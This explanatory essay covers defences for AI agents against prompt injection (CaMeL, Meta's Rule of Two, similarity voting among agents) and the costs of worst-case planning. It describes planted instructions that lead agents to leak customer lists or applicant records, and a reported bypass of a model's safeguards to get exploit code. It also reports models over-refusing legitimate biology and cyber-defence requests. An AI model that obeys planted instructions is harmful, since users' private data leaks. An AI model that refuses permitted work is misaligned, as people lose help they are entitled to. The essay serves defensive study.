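CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes its plan before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the data the tools return. A second model, the reader, receives that data but has no tools.

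*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-step plan. Suppose a worker asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the team's messages and tell him the meeting is at 3pm. One message contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to an attacker.

1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the messages, have the reader pick out Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to it.
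2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reader goes through the messages and returns an address. The planted instruction may fool it, but it can't send anything, and no step in the program touches the customer list.
4. The address inherits the labels of the messages it came from.
5. Before sending, the software checks the labels on the recipient and the text against its policy, then allows or refuses the step.

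The last check matters because the attacker may have tricked the reader into returning a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned but send the message to the wrong person. A policy against writing to addresses found in untrusted material would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same messages. The worker would then have to type in the address or approve it.

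CaMeL checks each step only when the program reaches it, so an agent can do a lot of work before the software blocks the final step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it starts and shows the planner what to repair. It can also enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before cutting a computer off from the network. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it also checks paths the program would never take.

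### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

False content can pass through the system without breaking any rule. If the worker asks for a summary of supplier emails to go to her manager, and one email gives a false price, the reader will include that price in the summary and the software will deliver it to a permitted recipient. An attacker can also influence choices that the plan leaves open, but can't add steps to it. If the plan is to book a room unless the meeting is cancelled, a false cancellation stops the booking.

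Other designs have a similar weakness. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits the types of action an agent may take, reports 14 cases in which the attack needed the same type of action as the user's task. If a user has asked for a payment, a rule that allows payments will also allow the attacker's.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent hands out work to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points.

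One reason is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. The researchers had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on what data could go where, so these losses come only from setting the plan in advance. A policy like the one that blocked Bob's address would probably add to them.

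*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a much larger loss. It gives CaMeL a usefulness score of 31.0%, compared with 95.1% for its own design, although CaMeL blocked more attacks (99.3% against 94.3%). This is a rival's test, but the two results together suggest that how much usefulness CaMeL loses depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email them to an outside address. That instruction never reached the planners of these two agents. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming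 from its user, so it added a step that emailed the records to the attacker.

The researchers proved that this weakness exists whenever agents can pass results on in their requests and at least one of them reads untrusted material. Some ordinary request will then let that material shape another agent's plan. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The software blocks anything a tool returned from entering the instructions, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

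They tested both versions with 949 planted attacks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Instructions and data also separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the 112 professional tasks, the extra separation lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average. The table provides little evidence of how much the newest models gain, because they already resist the stock attacks used in this kind of test, as *APPA* (2026) also points out. CaMeL is most valuable against new attacks, because it protects the plan whether or not the model recognises them.

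### Giving up one of three powers

A much simpler approach is to deny the agent part of what an attacker needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), adapted from Willison's "lethal trifecta", limits an unsupervised agent to at most two of three powers in a session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Because the third power includes changing things, the rule covers deleted files and false payments as well as data theft.

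Meta shows what an email assistant would look like under each choice:

| Power given up | How the assistant works |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only messages from trusted senders |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

Meta's rule is easy to apply and needs no second model, but it restricts the whole session. CaMeL is meant to keep all three powers and restrict individual pieces of data instead, which requires more software and more careful policies. A company with a few simple agents would probably do better with Meta's rule. It should apply the rule to a team of agents as a whole, because agents that pass messages to each other can combine their powers.

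When a task needs all three powers, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions. Meta acknowledges that people may click through a warning without reading it. They may also turn approvals off. One of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only if the developer had done so.

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, object that private data can leak without any untrusted input. In their example, a manager, Alice, is allowed to see the salary of an employee, Aron, but the agent confuses him with Aaron and sends her the wrong record. Meta's rule would not prevent this, and Meta says the rule isn't meant to cover agents' mistakes. In *AgentCrypt*, software outside the agent encrypts each record so that only people allowed to read it can open it, so Alice gets a file she can't open. In 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84% of the time,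 and no private data leaked. The guarantee covers only data that somebody has labelled, and it doesn't make the agent's answers correct.

The labels have to cover results as well as records. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks the system to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and Bob's if he doesn't. She may see either figure, but she can work out from the one she gets whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. The software therefore restricts a result to people who may see all the data used to produce it. Taken too far, this rule makes a system useless. A language model mixes all its input together, so an answer based on a whole mailbox inherits every restriction in the mailbox, and hardly anyone may read it.

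### Outvoting a malicious minority

Permissions can limit what an agent does, but they don't show whether its answer is true. A company can check the answer by giving the same job to several agents. If ten agents answer a yes-or-no question and all the honest ones are right, six honest agents outvote four malicious ones. The group is then *t*-immune for *t* up to four, as long as a trusted manager collects the answers.

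Written answers rarely match word for word, so the manager can't count votes. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar each pair is on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. If at most *f* of the *m* agents are malicious, each answer's score is its total similarity to the *m* − *f* − 2 other answers most like it. The manager picks the answer with the highest score.

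With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer is compared with its six closest neighbours. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the malicious ones, an honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The two malicious agents can submit identical answers, which have a similarity of 1, but the other five neighbours of each are honest, so each scores only 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. To outscore an honest answer, their answer would need a similarity of more than 0.88 to the honest ones, which would make it nearly an honest answer.

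Wang and colleagues prove a general version. If honest answers are probably close to the correct one, the chosen answer will probably be fairly close too, even if it came from a malicious agent. The possible error is larger than the honest agents' own error by a factor of

(1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)))²

This is about 10 with two malicious agents out of ten, and 25 with four. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as honest answers spread out:

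| Similarity of honest answers to the correct one | Guarantee with 2 of 10 malicious | Guarantee with 4 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | none |
| 0.80 | none | none |

In the paper's tests without attacks, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones. If individual answers were no closer than that, the theorem guaranteed nothing, and the only support for the method comes from the experiments.

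The researchers tested the new rule on 500 tasks they wrote in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. They made two agents in a group of ten malicious and let the attacker refine its answers for up to 15 rounds against a copy of the system. Attacks on other ways of combining answers, such as having the manager summarise them, succeeded up to 100% of the time. Attacks on the new rule succeeded at most 2% of the time, even when the attacker knew the rule and could read the honest answers. The success rate stayed very low when three of the ten agents were malicious.

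The rule failed when the manager assumed one malicious agent and there were two. Assuming too many barely affected answer quality, so a cautious company can assume the maximum, which is four in a group of ten.

However, the false answers that attackers tried to get accepted were very different from the true ones, with a similarity of only about 0.3. A more careful attacker might copy an honest answer and change one digit of an account number, and the result could easily pass the 0.88 mark in the example above. The researchers also replaced an earlier set of open-ended tasks with ones with a single correct solution. Honest agents asked to draft a business strategy might disagree so much that there is no recognisable majority answer, and Wang and colleagues accept that their guarantee may not hold in such cases.

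### Why copies of one model may fail together

Voting works best when agents make mistakes independently. If nine agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Copies of one model are closer to the second case. They have the same training, so they share blind spots and any backdoor. Suppose eight honest copies read the same planted web page and repeat its false claim, while a ninth agent on a different model gets it right. The similarity rule would choose the false answer, even though nobody has taken over the eight agents and the count of malicious members is still zero. The rule relies on honest agents agreeing because they are right, but copies can also agree because they made the same mistake.

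In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that several imperfect safeguards can add up to a robust one if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also note that agents may be copies of a single model, which they expect to help the agents work together. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent it checks would be a poor second safeguard, because a trick that fools the agent may also fool the monitor.

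Using different models should help keep a system safe. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of models their agents could draw on from two to eight, attacks succeeded less often. But their attacker controlled particular agents and did not try to fool the honest ones, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often the same trick fools different models. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, some attack strategies worked on models from several companies, so different models do not fail fully independently.

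### Speed, money and use

*ToolFence* (2026) timed several defences on 200 tasks. An unprotected agent took 6.3 seconds on average. One running CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, nearly 13 times as long, because CaMeL queries its models repeatedly to write and run the plan. *ToolFence*'s own design, which automatically approves calls that match an agreed plan and reviews only the rest, took about 10 seconds.

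*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks a coding agent's requests to the operating system and asks a language model to judge the doubtful ones. This raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. The extra cost was only about a third of a cent, so most users would mind the delay more. An older design that called a model about 64 times per task raised both time and cost more than fourfold. With voting, ten agents doing the same job use roughly ten times as much computing power as one.

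The results for CaMeL and the similarity rule come from benchmarks, not from companies using them. Commercial products have adopted some of the simpler measures. Claude Code, for example, now combines a model's judgement of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that agents mostly fall back on the operating system's permissions. These can keep an agent out of a folder, but they can't ensure that an email it sends is the one its user wanted.

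## When is planning for the worst case a mistake?

A defence such as CaMeL slows an agent down on every task, including the many that nobody attacks. Besides taking time and money, worst-case planning can deprive a player of the benefits of working with others, because the player always expects betrayal.

### The stag hunt

Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Suppose two companies could build a shared system for tracing attackers, or each could spend the effort on its own defences. One company's payoffs are:

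| | Partner joins in | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Join in** | 4 | 0 |
| **Play safe** | 3 | 3 |

The company's maximin value, the most it can guarantee, is 3. A maximin player therefore always plays safe and never gets 4. It would do the same if the joint system were worth 1,000, because it compares only the worst result of each choice.

If the partner fails to join with probability *f*, joining yields 4(1 − *f*) on average, which is more than the 3 from playing safe whenever *f* is below a quarter. With a partner who fails 5% of the time, joining yields 3.8, so a company that plays safe gives up 0.8 on average.

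In a zero-sum game, von Neumann's theorem shows that a maximin strategy is also the right one against a rational opponent. The stag hunt is different because it has two stable outcomes. Both companies join if each expects the other to join, and neither does if each expects the other to stay out. Two maximin players both stay out, which is the worse outcome, and each concludes from the other's choice that it was right to be careful.

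### When caution looks like a threat

Caution does more damage when the other side can mistake it for hostility. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The other side then arms too, which seems to confirm the first side's fear. With the payoffs above, each side stops cooperating once it believes the chance of betrayal is just one in four.

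Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a case like this between states. If the United States seemed close to building AI that could overwhelm every other country, a rival might start a war to prevent it, or develop its own AI recklessly to keep up. The rival would only have to believe that such AI was possible. It might also blame the American government for a private company's work. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the Go program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although Google DeepMind had built it.

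Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by making promises that carry a large penalty if broken, or by limiting its own ability to threaten their survival. But they think a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. Still, a rival who is unsure of American intentions may need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse risk. The argument is theoretical, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

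AI developers can get into the same position. A developer that believes its competitors will skip safety tests has a reason to skip its own, even if all of them would rather run them.

### How AI models play these games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested what language models do in such situations. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival will do. The researchers then had 15 models play these games, each against itself and without communicating.

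The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall. The results varied a lot by game and by model:

| Game | What makes it hard | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by cheating | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating is risky if the other side doesn't | 57% | 20% and 85% |
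| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% | 50% and 92% |

A model that played safe in the stag hunt was not necessarily making a mistake. The joint effort yields 4 if the partner joins and 0 if not, while playing safe yields 3, so joining is the better choice only if the partner joins more than 75% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5.2 both chose the joint effort only 31% of the time, which means that, on average, each copy chose it at most about 66% of the time. Any player paired with GPT-5.2, including another copy of it, would therefore do better to play safe.

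Changing what the players expect of each other can get them out of this. In a further test with six models, Cobben and colleagues added a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each player, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But reassurance can also make outcomes worse. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When the models could exchange messages, they often took the other's promise to swerve as a reason to drive straight on. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and to 38% with binding contracts.

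The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was tested with a partner who wanted to do harm. The results show that AI systems can miss the benefits of cooperation even when no one is attacking them, but not how much trust would be safe if someone were.

### What false alarms cost

An AI company deals with millions of people it can't identify, and nearly all of them are honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches every malicious request but also stops 1% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 100 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones.

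Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm. If each false alarm costs an honest user $2 of time, a malicious request would have to cause more than about $200 of damage on average for the filter to be worth having. Help with biological weapons could easily cause that much damage, but rude poems would not.

In practice, false alarm rates on sensitive subjects are often far above 1%. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 4,226 biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests, and the models refused 20% of them. Three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so many of its refusals had little to do with risk.

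Stricter models tend to refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 between how well models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones that touched on sensitive subjects, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless questions.

Refusals can also leave other people less safe. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them outright, and the rate was highest for some of the most important work:

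| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often. When the researchers removed such explanations from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model can't always believe a claim of permission, since GTG-1002's operators lied about having it, but treating the claim as a sign of guilt mostly penalises honest people.

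### Blocking too much on purpose

Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first blocked almost all biology questions because the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter.

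This was less wasteful than it sounds, because the filter passed blocked questions to a less capable model and users usually still got an answer. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have affected everyone. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The filter still diverts work in areas such as virology and drug design, so it now mainly affects professional biologists.

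The US government's worst-case response to Fable 5 in June is harder to defend. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

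Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the suspension took a useful model away from users for nearly three weeks without keeping that code from anyone. This is Anthropic's account of a decision that hurt its business, but it points to a general error in worst-case planning, which is to count harm an attacker could do just as easily without the system as part of the system's risk.

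### Attackers who count the cost

A stronger objection to minimax is that it assumes the attacker will always attack. Most criminals want money, and they stop when an attack costs more than it brings in. Anthropic makes a limited version of this argument for its own filters. It doubts that any model can completely resist jailbreaks, but says its filters make successful ones very costly to produce.

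The company with two systems, worth 8 and 4, shows how much difference this can make. When it could guard only one system at a time, its best plan was to guard the first with probability 2/3, which kept its expected loss to at most 2.67. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the company loses, but each attack costs the attacker 3. Attacking either system brings in only 2.67 on average, so a profit-seeking attacker stays away and the company loses nothing.

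The company could even leave both systems unguarded one day in eight. If it protects the first system on five days in eight and the second on two, an attack on either brings in exactly 3 on average, which leaves the attacker no profit. If the company is wrong to assume that the attacker cares about the cost, it loses 3 on average instead of 2.67, a small increase.

This argument works for ordinary crime, but it depends on knowing who the attackers are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several users whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. The users had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant harm. If it can't tell which of the users it caught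 were dangerous, it has little chance of estimating how many dangerous ones it missed. Some attackers also don't care about profit. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Attackers also choose their targets. If only one request in 10,000 on some subject is malicious, the filter may have driven attackers away, and the rate could rise if the company relaxed the filter. Zhipu's staff similarly gave up on Fable and moved to models with weaker safeguards.

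Averages are a poor guide to harms that nobody can undo. A bank can recover from a fraud with next month's profits, so it can reasonably weigh its average losses against the cost of prevention. But a policy that carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster each year has about a 40% chance of causing one within 50 years, however well it does in the meantime. Maximin is easiest to justify for these harms, especially when the cautious choice sacrifices little usefulness, as when a weaker model can answer most of the blocked questions.

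### Putting a number on malice

For other decisions, a defender can plan for something between full trust and full suspicion. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives each player a known probability of being malicious. The players share resources such as roads or servers, which slow down as more people use them. A selfish player tries to minimise its own expected delay, while a malicious one tries to slow the others down. If nine other players are each malicious with probability 0.1, a selfish player plans for about one attacker rather than none or nine.

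The same approach shows when a joint project is too risky. Suppose each partner independently has a 5% chance of being malicious, and a single malicious partner makes the project fail. The project then succeeds about 77% of the time with five partners and 74% with six. With the payoffs from the stag hunt, a company should therefore join a project with five partners but not one with six.

Gairing found that some of these games have no equilibrium unless the players choose at random. Finding out whether a particular game has an equilibrium without random choices can be extremely difficult, even if only one player might be malicious. Using the price of malice, which compares the players' costs with and without malicious players, he also found that the possibility of malice reduces the honest players' delays in some games, much like the fear factor in the virus game.

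*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a related compromise, in which an opponent does as much harm as it can with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. The solution is maximin when that probability is one and an ordinary Nash equilibrium when it is zero.

These methods suit decisions that a company makes often and can check afterwards, such as whether to block a payment or a new account. The company can then estimate the share of malicious players from its own records. The methods are much less useful against a new kind of attack, because the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows.

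### Minimising regret

A defender who can't estimate that probability can minimise regret instead of loss. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost if the defender had known the facts. Suppose a developer has to choose how strict a new filter should be, without knowing whether it will face few attackers or many. The table gives the total cost of attacks and false alarms in each case, with the regret in brackets:

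| Filter | Few attackers | Many attackers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 (25) | 30 (0) | 25 |
| Moderate | 12 (7) | 40 (10) | 10 |
| Loose | 5 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |

A developer who follows minimax will choose the strict filter, because its loss is never more than 30. But if there are few attackers, the strict filter's loss is 25 higher than necessary. The moderate filter's loss is never more than 10 above that of the best choice, so a developer who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose it.

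In the stag hunt, a player who minimises regret also responds to the size of the reward, which a maximin player ignores. If the joint effort pays 4, the largest possible regret is 1 from playing safe and 3 from joining in, so the player still plays safe. If it pays 8, the largest regret from playing safe rises to 5 while the largest from joining in stays at 3, so the player joins in.

This method works well for one-off decisions with limited losses, such as setting the first version of a filter or deciding whether to share information with a competitor. When one outcome is a catastrophe, it is hardly less cautious than worst-case planning, because the regret from failing to prevent the catastrophe outweighs any other regret. It can also be inconsistent, since adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others has the smallest regret.

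### Exploiting a weak opponent safely

When the same contest repeats, a defender can learn how its opponent behaves. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium player keeps choosing all three moves at random and breaks even on average. Playing paper would win every round, unless the opponent has been waiting for this and switches to scissors.

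In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how to exploit some weak opponents without giving up the guaranteed value of the game, which they had earlier conjectured was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the method depends on "gifts", which are mistakes by the opponent that leave the player better off than its guarantee. The player keeps a running total of these gifts and never risks more than it has gained from them.

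Suppose our company also has a third system, worth 1, which it never guards. An attacker who strikes it gains 1, instead of the average of 2.67 from attacking either of the others. Each such attack is therefore a gift of 1.67 to the company. If the company guarded the third system for a day, it would leave the first open and could lose 8, which is 5.33 more than its guarantee. After four attacks on the third system, the company has saved 6.67, which is enough to cover that risk. If the attacker strikes the third system again, the company loses nothing. If the attacker was only pretending to be foolish and strikes the first system, the company's average loss over the five days is still below 2.67.

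The method cannot help in rock-paper-scissors. No choice is a mistake against someone who plays all three at random, so even an opponent who always plays rock never gives a gift.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let a player risk a small fixed amount per round before it has received any gifts. Their program models the opponent and works out a strategy to exploit it. Before using that strategy, the program calculates how much it could lose against the best possible reply, and rejects it if the loss is over the limit. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. In a small version of poker, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a more conservative method and stayed within its limit. A simpler mixture of cautious and exploitative play exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.6.

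These guarantees hold in games small enough for a computer to calculate the best reply exactly. They could apply to patrols or random fraud checks, where the defender knows the possible attacks and faces them repeatedly. They do not apply to an AI agent reading strangers' emails, because nobody can calculate the worst email it might receive.
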